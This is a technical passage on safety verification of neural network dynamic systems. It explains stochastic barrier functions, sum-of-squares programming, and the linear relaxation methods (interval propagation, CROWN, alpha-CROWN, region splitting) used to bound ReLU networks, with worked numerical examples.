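# Piecewise-Linear Bounds on Neural Networks in Sum-of-Squares Safety Verification

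## Barrier functions, sums of squares, and why a neural network fits neither

Safety verification means proving, before a system goes into use, that its state will stay within set limits, for example that a robot keeps to its lane or that a balanced pole never tips too far. When random disturbances act on the system, engineers can rarely prove that it will always stay safe, so they look for a guaranteed lower bound on the probability that it will. A barrier function is one way to get such a bound. It assigns a number to every state of the system, low where the system starts and at least 1 where it would be unsafe. If that number rises only slowly on average, the system is unlikely to reach the unsafe states soon. The standard way to find a barrier function is sum-of-squares programming, a kind of convex optimisation over polynomials.

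Many systems that need such a guarantee have no standard formula for their motion, so a neural network trained on recorded data predicts the next state from the current one. Sum-of-squares programming cannot handle the network directly because it is not a polynomial. *Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Dynamic Systems via Stochastic Barrier Functions* (Mazouz, Muvvala and colleagues, 2022) proposed dividing the set of safe states into regions and bounding the network between two linear functions in each.

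### The system and the guarantee

The system moves in discrete time steps according to

xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ) + vₖ

Here xₖ is the state at step k, a list of n real numbers such as positions and velocities. The function f is a trained feed-forward network, in which each layer forms weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and passes every sum through a fixed non-linear function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The term vₖ is Gaussian noise with mean zero and a known covariance, independent from step to step. This system is called a neural network dynamic model.

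Such models come largely from robotics. Some machines, including soft robots, have no usable equations of motion, so engineers fit a network to recorded movements instead. In reinforcement learning, a controller improves by trial and error, and a learned model lets it practise on fast simulated runs. The controller is often a network too. It takes in the state and passes its output to the model, so the two form one larger network that maps each state directly to the next. This is why the equation above has no separate control input. Mazouz and colleagues trained combined networks like this for a pendulum, a pole on a cart, a two-link arm and a wheeled robot, with up to five hidden layers and up to 512 neurons per layer.

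The guarantee refers to a safe set Xₛ, in which the system must stay, an initial set X₀ inside it, and the unsafe set Xᵤ, which is everything outside Xₛ. For the pendulum, Mazouz and colleagues counted a state as safe if the angle was within 12 degrees of zero and the angular velocity was between −1 and 1, and they started the pendulum within 5 degrees of zero. The quantity to bound is the probability that the state stays in Xₛ for N steps, taken from the worst starting state in X₀. N has to be finite because Gaussian noise is unbounded and will eventually push the system out of a bounded safe set. The probability of staying safe forever is therefore zero, as Laurenti and Lahijanian (2023) point out in *A Unifying Perspective for Safety of Stochastic Systems*.

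Simulation is the obvious first resort, and it is cheap, but it cannot settle the matter. Suppose 1,000 simulated runs from one starting state all stay safe. That supports the claim, at 95 per cent confidence, that the chance of failure from that state is below about 0.3 per cent. It is still a statistical statement, and it covers one starting state out of infinitely many. A network can behave quite differently at a state close by. Nor can one simply compute the distribution of future states: after one step from a known state it is Gaussian, but after two it is a Gaussian pushed through a network, for which no formula exists. (A proof, when there is one, concerns the model f with its noise. Whether the model matches the real machine is a separate question.)

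### From one step to N steps

A barrier function B is a function of the state that meets four conditions, for some numbers η and β between 0 and 1:

- B(x) ≥ 0 for every state x
- B(x) ≤ η for every x in X₀
- B(x) ≥ 1 for every x in Xᵤ
- E[B(f(x) + v)] ≤ B(x) + β for every x in Xₛ

The symbol E stands for the average over the noise, so the last line, the growth condition, limits how much B may rise on average in one step. Together the conditions imply the safety bound:

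P(safe for N steps) ≥ 1 − (η + βN)

Each condition involves at most one step of the system, so there is no need to work out where the system will be after that. This is the method's main attraction.

Steinhardt and Tedrake, in *Finite-time Regional Verification of Stochastic Nonlinear Systems*, prove the bound by freezing the system at the moment it leaves the safe set. Let x̃ₖ be the stopped process. It equals xₖ for as long as the system has stayed in Xₛ, and from the first unsafe state onwards it stays at that unsafe state. A path that leaves Xₛ and later comes back therefore still counts as a failure at step N, because its frozen copy never comes back. Freezing also repairs a gap in the growth condition, which holds only on Xₛ. While the path is safe, B rises by at most β on average, and once the path is frozen B does not change at all. So for every k, frozen or not,

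E[B(x̃ₖ₊₁) | x̃ₖ] ≤ B(x̃ₖ) + β

Averaging over x̃ₖ and chaining the N inequalities together gives

E[B(x̃_N)] ≤ B(x₀) + βN ≤ η + βN

By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity with average m is at least 1 with probability at most m. This applies to B, which is never negative. If the system has left Xₛ by step N, then x̃_N lies in Xᵤ, where B is at least 1. The probability that the system has left Xₛ by step N is therefore at most η + βN.

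### Where the conditions come from

Harold Kushner set out the inequality in his 1967 book *Stochastic Stability and Control*, before the method was developed. *Some Basic Ideas in Stochastic Stability* (Kushner, 1974) summarises the discrete-time case. If a non-negative function V of the state never rises on average, the probability that it ever reaches a level λ is at most V(x)/λ, where x is the starting state. The values of V along a path then form a supermartingale, which Kushner compares to a gambler's fortune in an unfair game. Kushner gave no general procedure for finding V.

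Convex optimisation supplied one between 2004 and 2007. *A Framework for Worst-Case and Stochastic Safety Verification Using Barrier Certificates* (Prajna, Jadbabaie and Pappas, 2007) used the name barrier certificate for a function whose existence proves safety, and showed that it can be constructed without computing the set of states the system can reach. The stochastic version required a true supermartingale, which means β = 0 in the notation above. Steinhardt and Tedrake (robotics conference 2011, journal 2012) searched over exponential functions and let the function's average rise by a limited amount at each step, which gave a bound for a finite horizon. *A Barrier Function Approach to Finite-Time Stochastic System Verification and Control* (Santoyo, Dutreix and Coogan, 2019; journal version 2021) returned to polynomials. It took the discrete-time theorem as a corollary of Kushner's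 and wrote the search for B as a sum-of-squares program. The four conditions above come from that paper, with one parameter fixed.

### A loss that grows with the horizon

Each step adds the same β to the bound on the failure probability, so the bound grows linearly with N. To certify a safety probability of 0.95 with η = 0.01, β can be at most 0.004 over 10 steps and at most 0.00004 over 1,000 steps. Horizons can be even longer. The first test in Steinhardt and Tedrake is a noisy pendulum that should stay within 30 degrees of upright for an hour, which is 360,000 steps in their model.

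Setting β = 0 would remove the loss, but no useful B allows this when the noise is Gaussian and the safe set is bounded. With β = 0, the bound would be 1 − η for every N, and since the system is certain to leave the safe set eventually, η would have to be at least 1.

Varying a parameter that the conditions above hold fixed can reduce the loss. Santoyo and colleagues write the growth condition as E[B(f(x) + v)] ≤ B(x)/α + β with α ≥ 1. Setting α = 1 gives the condition above, while a larger α uses a stable system's tendency to reduce B when B is high. For example, suppose the one-dimensional system xₖ₊₁ = xₖ/2 + vₖ has noise of standard deviation 0.1, is safe between −1 and 1, and starts within 0.25 of zero. With B(x) = x², the average of B after one step is x²/4 + 0.01, so α = 4 and β = 0.01 satisfy the condition. With α = 1 the best β is also 0.01, and for N = 100 the linear bound on the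 failure probability is 0.0625 + 1, which is useless. With α = 4, the theorem gives a safety probability of at least (1 − η)(1 − β)ᴺ, about 0.34. This is still far below the true probability, since the system rarely goes beyond 0.5 in either direction, but the bound stays above zero for every N.

Because the extra parameter α divides the unknown B, the search for both at once is no longer convex, so Santoyo and colleagues try values of α one at a time. Mazouz and colleagues set α = 1 for networks. Chen, Li and Yin (2025), in *On the Construction of Barrier Certificates*, found that the proof for the version with α needs 1/α + β ≥ 1 only to cover states that are already unsafe. They give new conditions that relax this requirement and yield tighter bounds.

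### How far the bound can fall below the truth

Dynamic programming defines the exact probability of failure backwards from step N. Let Vₖ(x) be the probability that a system in state x at step k is unsafe then or becomes unsafe by step N. V_N is 1 on Xᵤ and 0 on Xₛ. For k < N, Vₖ(x) is 1 if x is in Xᵤ, and if x is in Xₛ it is the average of Vₖ₊₁ over the next state. Exact computation is impossible on a continuous state space, because every backward step needs an average at infinitely many states.

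Laurenti and Lahijanian show that a barrier function is a shortcut through this recursion. Start with B in place of V_N, which is sound because B is at least V_N everywhere. Each backward step then adds at most β, so that

Vₖ(x) ≤ B(x) + (N − k)β

and at k = 0 this is the safety bound again. Written this way, the two places where the bound loses accuracy are easy to find. B lies above the function it replaces, which jumps from 0 to 1 at the edge of the safe set. And β is the largest average rise anywhere in Xₛ, yet the bound adds it at every step for every path, including paths that stay far from any state where B rises that fast.

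Reducing one of these losses tends to increase the other. Laurenti and Lahijanian demonstrate this on a very simple system, the random walk xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + vₖ, where the noise vₖ has standard deviation 0.1. The walk starts within 0.25 of zero, is safe between −1 and 1, and runs for N = 10 steps. If B is the jump function, 0 on the safe set and 1 outside, then η = 0. But a walk at the edge of the safe set has an even chance of stepping out, so β is about 0.5. Over ten steps this adds up to a loss of about 5, and a loss of 1 is already enough to reduce the safety bound to zero. The function B(x) = x² rises gradually instead. Since the average of (x + v)² is x² + 0.01, β is 0.01 at every state, η is 0.0625, and the safety bound is 1 − 0.1625 = 0.8375. The table compares this calculation with the figures that Laurenti and Lahijanian report.

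| Method | Lower bound on staying safe for 10 steps |
|---|---|
| Jump function as barrier | 0 |
| B(x) = x², by hand | 0.8375 |
| Sum-of-squares barrier, degree 4 | 0.8275 |
| Sum-of-squares barrier, degree 8 | 0.8379 |
| Sum-of-squares barrier, degrees 12 and 16 | 0.8386 |
| Neural network as barrier | 0.802 |
| Finite Markov chain, cells 0.02 wide | 0.975 |
| True probability | 0.9884 |

The true risk is 0.0116, and the best barrier in the table bounds it by 0.1614, about fourteen times as high. Raising the degree from 12 to 16 did not improve the bound. The low-degree results should not count for much. Laurenti and Lahijanian report 0.001 for degree 2, and x² does far better. It also beats their degree-4 barrier, although a search over degree 4 includes x². The finite Markov chain comes from dividing the safe set into small cells and running the recursion on them. Its bound converges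 to the true probability as the cells shrink, but the computation required grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Laurenti and Lahijanian find no such convergence guarantee for barrier functions in general, which they attribute to the uniform β.

A sharper general inequality would not help much. Kushner remarks that the supermartingale inequality can hold with equality when only the supermartingale condition is known, and that good functions are therefore "tailored to the system". B can also change with time, so that it is strict early and lenient late. *Controlled Supermartingale Functions for Stochastic Differential Equations* (Ghanbarpour, Berger and Sankaranarayanan, 2025) does this in continuous time and gets sharper bounds. Work on networks starts from the basic form with a single B and a single β, so any certificate for a network has this looseness in addition to any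 that the network introduces.

### Why B cannot be linear

Linear functions cannot serve as useful barriers, although they would make the search much easier and would be easy to combine with linear bounds on a network. A linear function has the form B(x) = kᵀx + c. If k is not zero, B is negative somewhere, but the conditions require B ≥ 0 on the whole state space because Gaussian noise can carry the system anywhere. If k is zero, B is constant, and since it must be at least 1 on the unsafe set, it is at least 1 on the initial set too. Then η ≥ 1 and the safety bound is zero. Mazouz and colleagues state this as a lemma and conclude that the degree of B must be at least 2. It must also be even, since a polynomial of odd degree takes negative values somewhere. Their experiments all use degree 4.

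The task is now to find a polynomial B of a chosen degree that satisfies several polynomial inequalities at infinitely many points. Deciding whether even a single fixed polynomial is non-negative everywhere is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known. Sum-of-squares programming replaces this question with an easier one.

### Sums of squares and the Gram matrix

A polynomial p is a sum of squares, or SOS, if one can write it as p₁² + p₂² + … + pᵣ² with polynomials pᵢ. Such a polynomial is obviously never negative. The useful fact is that a computer can test for the property with matrices. Let z be the list of all monomials up to half the degree of p. Then p is SOS exactly when

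p = zᵀGz

for some symmetric matrix G that is positive semidefinite, meaning that uᵀGu ≥ 0 for every vector u. The matrix G is called a Gram matrix of p. If G is positive semidefinite, one can factor it as LᵀL, and then p is the sum of the squares of the entries of Lz.

Take p(x) = x⁴ − x² + 1. The monomials are z = (1, x, x²). Multiplying out zᵀGz and comparing coefficients with p fixes most of the entries, but not all of them, because x² arises in two ways: as x times x, and as 1 times x². One entry c stays free:

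```
          1      0      c
G  =      0   −1−2c     0
          c      0      1
```

With c = 0, the middle entry is −1, so G is not positive semidefinite. With c = −1, the middle entry is 1, G is positive semidefinite, and the factorisation gives p = (1 − x²)² + x². Every c from −1 to −1/2 works, and each gives a different decomposition. For c = −1/2, the decomposition is p = (x² − 1/2)² + 3/4, which also shows that the minimum of p is 3/4.

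Finding G is a semidefinite program (SDP), an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear equations in which certain matrices of unknowns must be positive semidefinite. The set of admissible matrices is convex, so every local optimum is global, and solvers run in time polynomial in the size of the problem. In the example, the polynomial p was given, but its coefficients enter the equations linearly, so they can be unknowns too. Solving a single SDP can then produce both a polynomial and a proof that it is non-negative, which makes it possible to search for a barrier function.

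Being SOS is sufficient for non-negativity but not, in general, necessary. The two properties coincide for polynomials in one variable and for quadratic polynomials in any number of variables. The best-known non-negative polynomial that is not SOS is Motzkin's, x⁴y² + x²y⁴ − 3x²y² + 1. An SOS search may therefore miss a valid barrier and return a weaker bound than the best one, or no useful bound. This does not compromise safety, because any inequality with an exact SOS decomposition is true.

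### Inequalities that hold only on a set

Only one of the barrier conditions applies to the whole state space. The others concern X₀, Xᵤ or Xₛ, and to require them everywhere would be absurd: B cannot be at most η and at least 1 at the same point. The remedy is to describe each set by polynomial inequalities and to attach a multiplier to each of them. Suppose X is the set where h₁(x) ≥ 0, …, hₗ(x) ≥ 0. To show that a polynomial γ is non-negative on X, look for SOS polynomials λ₁, …, λₗ such that

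γ − λ₁h₁ − … − λₗhₗ is SOS

At any point of X the products λᵢhᵢ are non-negative, so γ is at least a sum of non-negative terms. Outside X the hᵢ may be negative and γ is free to be negative too. (Mazouz and colleagues print the corresponding corollary the wrong way round, as if every γ that is non-negative on X passed the test. Their proof uses only the valid direction.)

This test misses little when X is bounded. By Putinar's theorem, if the description of X includes a bound on the size of x, every polynomial that is strictly positive on X has multipliers of this kind. The theorem puts no limit on their degree, however, and guarantees nothing for unbounded sets. *On Completeness of SDP-Based Barrier Certificate Synthesis over Unbounded Domains* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2023) states the theorem in full and gives a small example in which the test fails. The polynomial x is non-negative on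 the set where x³ ≥ 0, so a certificate would have the form x = λ₀ + λ₁x³, with λ₀ and λ₁ SOS. Setting x = 0 shows that λ₀ vanishes there, and an SOS polynomial that vanishes at 0 is divisible by x². The right-hand side is therefore divisible by x², which is impossible because the left-hand side is x. In their example, this is enough to make the program reject a valid barrier. This matters here because Xᵤ, everything outside the safe set, is usually unbounded.

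The user chooses the degree of the multipliers, and the certificate can fail if that degree is too low. *On Polynomial Stochastic Barrier Functions* (Amorese and Lahijanian, 2025) plots a polynomial of degree 6 that is visibly non-negative between 0 and 1. The certificate fails with a multiplier of degree 2 but succeeds with one of degree 6, and also follows the polynomial much more closely from below. But higher degrees mean more unknowns in the SDP. The software package described in *StochasticBarrier.jl* (Mazouz, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2026) defaults to degree 4 for the barrier and 2 for the multipliers.

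### The search for B when the dynamics are polynomial

Suppose for the moment that f is a known polynomial. The growth condition contains the average of B(f(x) + v) over the noise, and this average turns out to be a polynomial again. In one dimension, with noise of standard deviation σ, expand a power of f(x) + v and average term by term. The average of vʲ is zero for odd j and 1·3·…·(j − 1)·σʲ for even j, so that

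E[(f + v)²] = f² + σ²

E[(f + v)⁴] = f⁴ + 6σ²f² + 3σ⁴

For a barrier B(x) = b₀ + b₂x² + b₄x⁴ the average is therefore

b₀ + b₂(f² + σ²) + b₄(f⁴ + 6σ²f² + 3σ⁴)

Since f is a polynomial in x, so is this expression, and the unknown coefficients b₀, b₂ and b₄ appear linearly in it. The same holds in several dimensions, where averages of products of noise components replace those of single powers. The noise is Gaussian only for convenience, since Amorese and Lahijanian note that any noise with finite moments will do.

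All the conditions now fit into one program. Let h₀, hᵤ and hₛ be the polynomials that describe the initial, unsafe and safe sets, and write λ₀, λᵤ and λₛ for their multipliers. The program is to minimise η + βN such that the following are all SOS:

- B
- η − B − λ₀h₀
- B − 1 − λᵤhᵤ
- B + β − E[B(f(x) + v)] − λₛhₛ

together with the multipliers themselves. If a set needs several inequalities, each gets its own multiplier. Where the unsafe set is a union of pieces, as it is outside a box, the third line appears once per piece. The unknowns are η, β and the coefficients of B and of the multipliers. All of them enter linearly, so the program is an SDP.

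For the earlier random walk, one solution that can be checked by eye is B = x², h₀ = 1/16 − x², hᵤ = x² − 1, λ₀ = λᵤ = 1 and λₛ = 0. The first expression is x², which is a square. The second reduces to η − 1/16, which is SOS if η is at least 0.0625. The third is zero. The fourth is β − 0.01, which is SOS if β is at least 0.01. The minimum of η + 10β is therefore 0.1625, which gives the same bound as before, 1 − 0.1625 = 0.8375.

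Polynomial dynamics can raise the degree of the barrier condition. If B has degree m and f has degree d, then B(f(x)) has degree md. For example, a pendulum model that replaces the sine with a cubic, combined with a barrier of degree 4, gives degree 12. Steinhardt and Tedrake expected the discrete-time search to quickly become infeasible for this reason, which was part of their case for exponential barriers. Linear dynamics do not raise the degree.

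### What goes wrong with a network inside

Now let f be a ReLU network. The noise causes no new trouble. If y stands for the network's output f(x), the average of B(y + v) is a polynomial in y, by the same calculation as before. The obstacle is the step from x to y. A network with a single neuron shows it: let f(x) = max(0, x) and B(x) = x². The growth condition asks that

B(x) + β − E[B(f(x) + v)] = x² + β − f(x)² − σ²

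be non-negative. For x ≥ 0 the right-hand side equals β − σ², and for x < 0 it equals x² + β − σ². With β = σ² the inequality holds everywhere, as anyone can see. But no polynomial equals this function, because a polynomial that is constant on a half-line is constant everywhere. There are no coefficients to compare with those of zᵀGz, and so there is no SOS constraint to write down. Smooth activation functions such as the hyperbolic tangent are no better, since they are not polynomials either.

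A ReLU network is piecewise linear. Wherever every neuron stays on one side of its kink, f is an affine function, and B(f(x)) is a polynomial of the same degree as B. One could split the safe set along all the kinks and write a separate SOS constraint for each piece, with no approximation, but all except small networks have too many pieces for this to be practical. A single layer of 128 neurons acting on four state variables, the smaller of the two cart-and-pole networks in Mazouz and colleagues, can divide the state space into up to 11 million pieces, and further layers subdivide them. Mazouz and colleagues therefore choose the regions themselves, using between 960 and 3,840 for that system. Within each region, they know only that the network lies between two linear functions.

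## How linear bounds on a network are computed

The computation runs separately for each region q. It starts from the network's weights and the limits of the region, usually a box, and produces two linear functions with

A₁x + b₁ ≤ f(x) ≤ A₂x + b₂ for every x in q

The inequalities bound each output coordinate separately, so a model with four state variables has four lower and four upper functions per region. The noise does not affect these bounds, because the system adds it to the network's output.

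Researchers developed these methods to prove that an image classifier gives the same label to every image in a small box around a particular image. The methods apply unchanged to a box of states.

One small network is enough to show every step:

f(x) = 0.8·ReLU(x) − 0.4·ReLU(−x), with x between −1 and 1

The network has one hidden layer with two neurons, whose inputs are z₁ = x and z₂ = −x. For positive x, only ReLU(x) contributes, so f(x) = 0.8x. For negative x, only ReLU(−x) contributes, so f(x) = 0.4x. The graph of f is a line with a bend at zero.

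### Interval propagation

The simplest method propagates intervals forward through the network. Suppose each input to a layer lies in a known interval. A weighted sum of the inputs is smallest when each input with a positive weight is at the lower end of its interval and each input with a negative weight is at the upper end. It is largest in the opposite case. ReLU is nondecreasing, so it maps an interval [l, u] to [ReLU(l), ReLU(u)]. Repeating these steps layer by layer gives an interval for each output.

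In the example, z₁ and z₂ both lie in [−1, 1], so both ReLU outputs lie in [0, 1]. The smallest possible value of f is then 0.8·0 − 0.4·1 = −0.4 and the largest is 0.8·1 − 0.4·0 = 0.8. This gives the first enclosure:

(a) −0.4 ≤ f(x) ≤ 0.8

These happen to be the exact minimum and maximum of f, but they enclose the function poorly because they are the same at every state. At x = −1, the network's output is −0.4, yet the interval allows any value up to 0.8. The growth condition compares B at the next state with B at the present state, and interval bounds do not relate the two states.

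In most networks the interval is also wider than the true range. For example, ReLU(x + 2) − ReLU(x + 1) is exactly 1 on the same region, because both neurons are always active. Interval propagation puts the two outputs in [1, 3] and [0, 2] and their difference in [−1, 3], because it doesn't account for the outputs rising and falling together.

Mazouz and colleagues list interval propagation as the fast but loose way to compute bounds for their regions. They instead used an existing toolbox for linear relaxation based perturbation analysis (LiRPA), which is slower but gives tighter bounds. LiRPA methods keep every bound as a linear function of x until the end.

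### Two lines around one neuron

Weighted sums are already linear, so the only thing to replace is the ReLU. Suppose that the input z of a neuron lies between l and u. If l ≥ 0, then ReLU(z) = z throughout, and if u ≤ 0, then ReLU(z) = 0 throughout. Such a neuron is stable on the region, and the replacement is exact. If l is negative and u is positive, the neuron is unstable, and two lines enclose it:

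αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), with α between 0 and 1

The upper line joins the two end points of the graph, (l, 0) and (u, u). The lower line, αz, passes through the origin and stays at or below ReLU for every α in the permitted range, because αz is at most z when z is positive and at most 0 when z is negative. This α is unrelated to the α in the growth condition of Santoyo and colleagues. The gap between the upper line and ReLU is largest at z = 0, where it equals −ul/(u − l). For l = −1 and u = 1, this is 1/2.

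Using both extreme lower lines at once, 0 and z, produces a triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) notes that this triangle is the strongest convex description of a ReLU when only the interval of its input is known. Most verifiers nevertheless use just one lower and one upper line, for speed. Kern, Antal and colleagues (2026) explain in *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions* that, with exactly two lines per neuron and under mild conditions, a simple substitution procedure gives the same bounds as a linear programming solver far more efficiently.

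### Backward substitution

That procedure is the core of CROWN, an algorithm from 2018. *Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) describes it as alternating between two steps, starting at the output and ending at the input. For example, the upper bound on one output starts as an exact weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs.

1. Replace each ReLU output in the sum by a line in that neuron's input z. If its coefficient is positive, use the upper line. If it is negative, use the lower line, since multiplying by a negative number reverses an inequality.
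2. Replace each z by the weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs that defines it. This step is exact.

Processing the last layer leaves a linear function of x that lies above the output on the whole region. A lower bound is computed the same way, with the choice of lines in step 1 reversed. A linear function on a box takes its smallest and largest values at corners, so a numerical bound is easy to compute.

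When linear bounds are propagated backward from the output, related terms can cancel. In the earlier example, ReLU(x + 2) − ReLU(x + 1) becomes (x + 2) − (x + 1) = 1, with no loss. Bounds can also be propagated forward, but Shen and Chou (2026), in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*, point out that this fixes each layer's relaxation without considering later layers, and the errors accumulate. In the backward direction, the sign of each coefficient already reflects everything between that neuron and the output.

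The lines in step 1 depend on l and u, so the algorithm first needs an interval for the input of every hidden neuron. CROWN gets these intervals by treating each hidden neuron as if it were an output and running the backward pass from there, layer after layer. This takes up most of the computation. *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2019) estimates that, for L layers of n neurons, it requires about Ln times as much computation as an ordinary forward pass. For five layers of 512 neurons, the largest size that Mazouz and colleagues used, that is equivalent to more than 2,500 forward passes per region, although a graphics processor can do many of them in parallel. The 2019 paper proposed reducing the computation by using interval propagation for the hidden layers and a single backward pass from the outputs. The factor then falls to the number of outputs,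 which in a dynamics model is the number of state variables.

Now the example. Both neurons have inputs in [−1, 1], so the upper lines are (x + 1)/2 for ReLU(x) and (1 − x)/2 for ReLU(−x). The lower lines are α₁x and −α₂x. In f, the coefficient of ReLU(x) is positive and that of ReLU(−x) is negative. The upper bound therefore uses the upper line for ReLU(x) and the lower line for ReLU(−x):

f(x) ≤ 0.8·(x + 1)/2 − 0.4·(−α₂x) = (0.4 + 0.4α₂)x + 0.4

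The lower bound uses the other two lines:

f(x) ≥ 0.8·α₁x − 0.4·(1 − x)/2 = (0.2 + 0.8α₁)x − 0.2

Setting both slopes to 1/2 gives the second enclosure:

(b) 0.6x − 0.2 ≤ f(x) ≤ 0.6x + 0.4

The two lines are 0.6 apart at every state, half the width of the interval in (a), and they rise with x, as the network's output does. But over the whole region they span −0.8 to 1.0, which is wider than the interval.

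### Choosing the slopes

Every choice of α between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so a program can search for the best one. α-CROWN does this by gradient ascent, with a separate α for each unstable neuron. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) describes the procedure, which begins with interval bounds for every layer. Each round recomputes the linear bounds by backward substitution, adjusts every α slightly in the direction that improves the final bound, and moves any α outside [0, 1] to the nearest endpoint. The bound is valid after every round, so the user can stop at any time. T rounds take T full backward passes. The older method DeepPoly corresponds to zero rounds, with each α set to 0 or 1 by a rule of thumb.

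The usual aim is to improve the worst value on the region. In the example, the minimum of the lower line is −0.4 − 0.8α₁ and the maximum of the upper line is 0.8 + 0.4α₂. Both are best when the slopes are zero:

(c) 0.2x − 0.2 ≤ f(x) ≤ 0.4x + 0.4

The extreme values are now −0.4 and 0.8, exactly those of f. As an enclosure of the whole function, though, (c) is no narrower than (b) on average. The gap between the two lines is

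0.6 + (0.2 + 0.4α₂ − 0.8α₁)x

which averages 0.6 over the region for every choice of slopes. Going from (b) to (c) reduces the gap to 0.4 at x = −1 and increases it to 0.8 at x = 1. At x = 0 the bounds are −0.2 and 0.4 whatever the slopes. So the objective that suits a classifier, a good worst value, need not be the right one for a barrier function, which depends on the enclosure at every state.

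### Smooth activation functions

For the hyperbolic tangent and similar functions, the choice of lines depends on curvature. Where the function is concave, as tanh is for positive z, the chord between the end points is a lower bound and any tangent is an upper bound. Where it is convex, the chord is an upper bound and any tangent is a lower bound. On an interval that spans both parts, both bounds are usually tangents. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) describe this construction for the sine in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*. They also give linear bounds for products of two variables, which makes it possible to bound a model that combines a network with known equations of motion. Backward substitution does not change, since it only needs a lower and an upper line for each operation.

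Instead of designing lines by hand for each new activation function, which is laborious, Kern and colleagues choose any slope m and shift the line up until it lies on or above the function on [l, u]. The required offset is the maximum of σ(z) − mz on that interval, where σ is the activation function. For tanh on [−1, 1] with m = 0.76, the derivative 1 − tanh²(z) equals m where tanh(z) = √0.24 ≈ 0.4899, so z ≈ 0.5359. The offset is therefore 0.4899 − 0.76·0.5359, or about 0.0826. By symmetry, tanh lies between 0.76z − 0.083 and 0.76z + 0.083, with the offset rounded up to keep the bounds valid. Because each slope has a valid offset, gradient methods can search over slopes, as α-CROWN does for ReLU. Where no formula gives the maximum, Kern and colleagues build a piecewise-linear envelope of the activation function once, before the search, and take the maximum over that envelope. Their method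 proved up to 7.8 times as many properties as earlier tools.

### The limit on relaxing neurons one at a time

The best linear enclosure of f is clearly tighter than (b) or (c). Since f bends upwards at zero, the chord from (−1, −0.4) to (1, 0.8) lies above it, and a line through the origin with slope 0.6 lies below:

(d) 0.6x ≤ f(x) ≤ 0.6x + 0.2

The gap is 0.2, a third of the gap in (b). No pair of lines can have a smaller gap at x = 0, because the lower line cannot exceed f(0) = 0 and the upper line must be at least 0.2 there. The upper line's bound at x = 0 is the average of its bounds at the two ends, −0.4 and 0.8.

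No choice of slopes leads to (d), and neither do the full triangles. At x = 0 the triangle for ReLU(x) permits every output from 0 to 1/2, and so does the triangle for ReLU(−x). Combining 1/2 for the first with 0 for the second gives 0.8·1/2 = 0.4, the same upper bound as before. In reality both outputs are zero at x = 0, and more generally they always differ by exactly x, since ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x. A relaxation that handles each neuron alone has no place for this equation. With it, f can be written as

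f(x) = 0.4·ReLU(x) + 0.4·(ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)) = 0.4·ReLU(x) + 0.4x

Only one ReLU now needs relaxing, and with α = 1/2 its two lines give exactly (d).

*Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two sources of looseness. Functional loss arises when the lines are not the best possible for the set of neuron inputs under consideration. Geometric loss arises when that set is larger than the set of inputs that can occur. The paper shows that α-CROWN has no functional loss in the worst value, because for some choice of slopes the bound is exact on the box of neuron inputs. The looseness comes from the box, which in the example is the square of all pairs (z₁, z₂) between −1 and 1, while the pairs that occur form only its diagonal z₂ = −z₁. No state x produces the pair (1, 0), but it is one of the pairs that force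 the upper bound at x = 0 up to 0.4.

This limit is known as the single-neuron convex barrier, an unrelated use of the word "barrier". Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, illustrate it with the maximum of two numbers between 0 and 1, written as x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). The maximum is at most 1, but the triangle relaxation gives an upper bound of 1.5. Rewriting the network can remove the problem for functions of one variable, as it did for f, but not for this function of two variables. According to earlier research that Mao and colleagues cite, no ReLU network that computes the maximum of two numbers has exact bounds under any single-neuron relaxation.

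### Splitting the region

Cutting the region at zero makes the difficulty disappear. On [−1, 0] the input of ReLU(x) is never positive and that of ReLU(−x) is never negative, and on [0, 1] it is the other way round. Both neurons are stable on each half, so every replacement is exact:

(e) f(x) = 0.4x on [−1, 0] and f(x) = 0.8x on [0, 1]

| Enclosure | Lower bound | Upper bound | Gap at x = −1, 0 and 1 |
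|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Intervals | −0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2, 1.2, 1.2 |
| (b) Lines, both α = 1/2 | 0.6x − 0.2 | 0.6x + 0.4 | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 |
| (c) Lines, both α = 0 | 0.2x − 0.2 | 0.4x + 0.4 | 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 |
| (d) Best single pair of lines | 0.6x | 0.6x + 0.2 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 |
| (e) Split at 0 | 0.4x, then 0.8x | 0.4x, then 0.8x | 0, 0, 0 |

Smaller regions give tighter bounds even though a cut rarely falls exactly on a bend, because more neurons become stable and those that remain unstable have narrower input intervals. For an interval from −r to r, the largest gap between ReLU and its upper line is r/2, so halving the interval halves the gap. With smooth activation functions, the gap between the curve and its chord shrinks faster, with the square of the interval's length. However, smaller regions are more numerous, and each adds its own constraints to the sum-of-squares program.

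The choice of which edge to cut also matters, and Li and colleagues describe two rules for boxes with several dimensions. The simpler rule is to cut the longest edge. The second is to multiply each edge's length by the magnitude of the corresponding coefficient in the current linear bound and cut the edge with the largest product, since its variable affects the bound most. They usually prefer the second rule, although it does not always help.

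### Why jumps between regions do no harm

The bounds of neighbouring regions generally differ where the regions meet. Suppose the cut in the example is at 0.5 instead of 0. On the right-hand region both neurons are stable, and both bounds equal 0.4 at x = 0.5. On the left-hand region, from −1 to 0.5, both neurons are unstable. With slopes of zero, the upper bound is 0.8(x + 1)/3 and the lower bound is −0.4(1 − 2x)/3, which equal 0.4 and 0 at x = 0.5. The lower bound therefore jumps from 0 to 0.4 at the cut, although the network is continuous.

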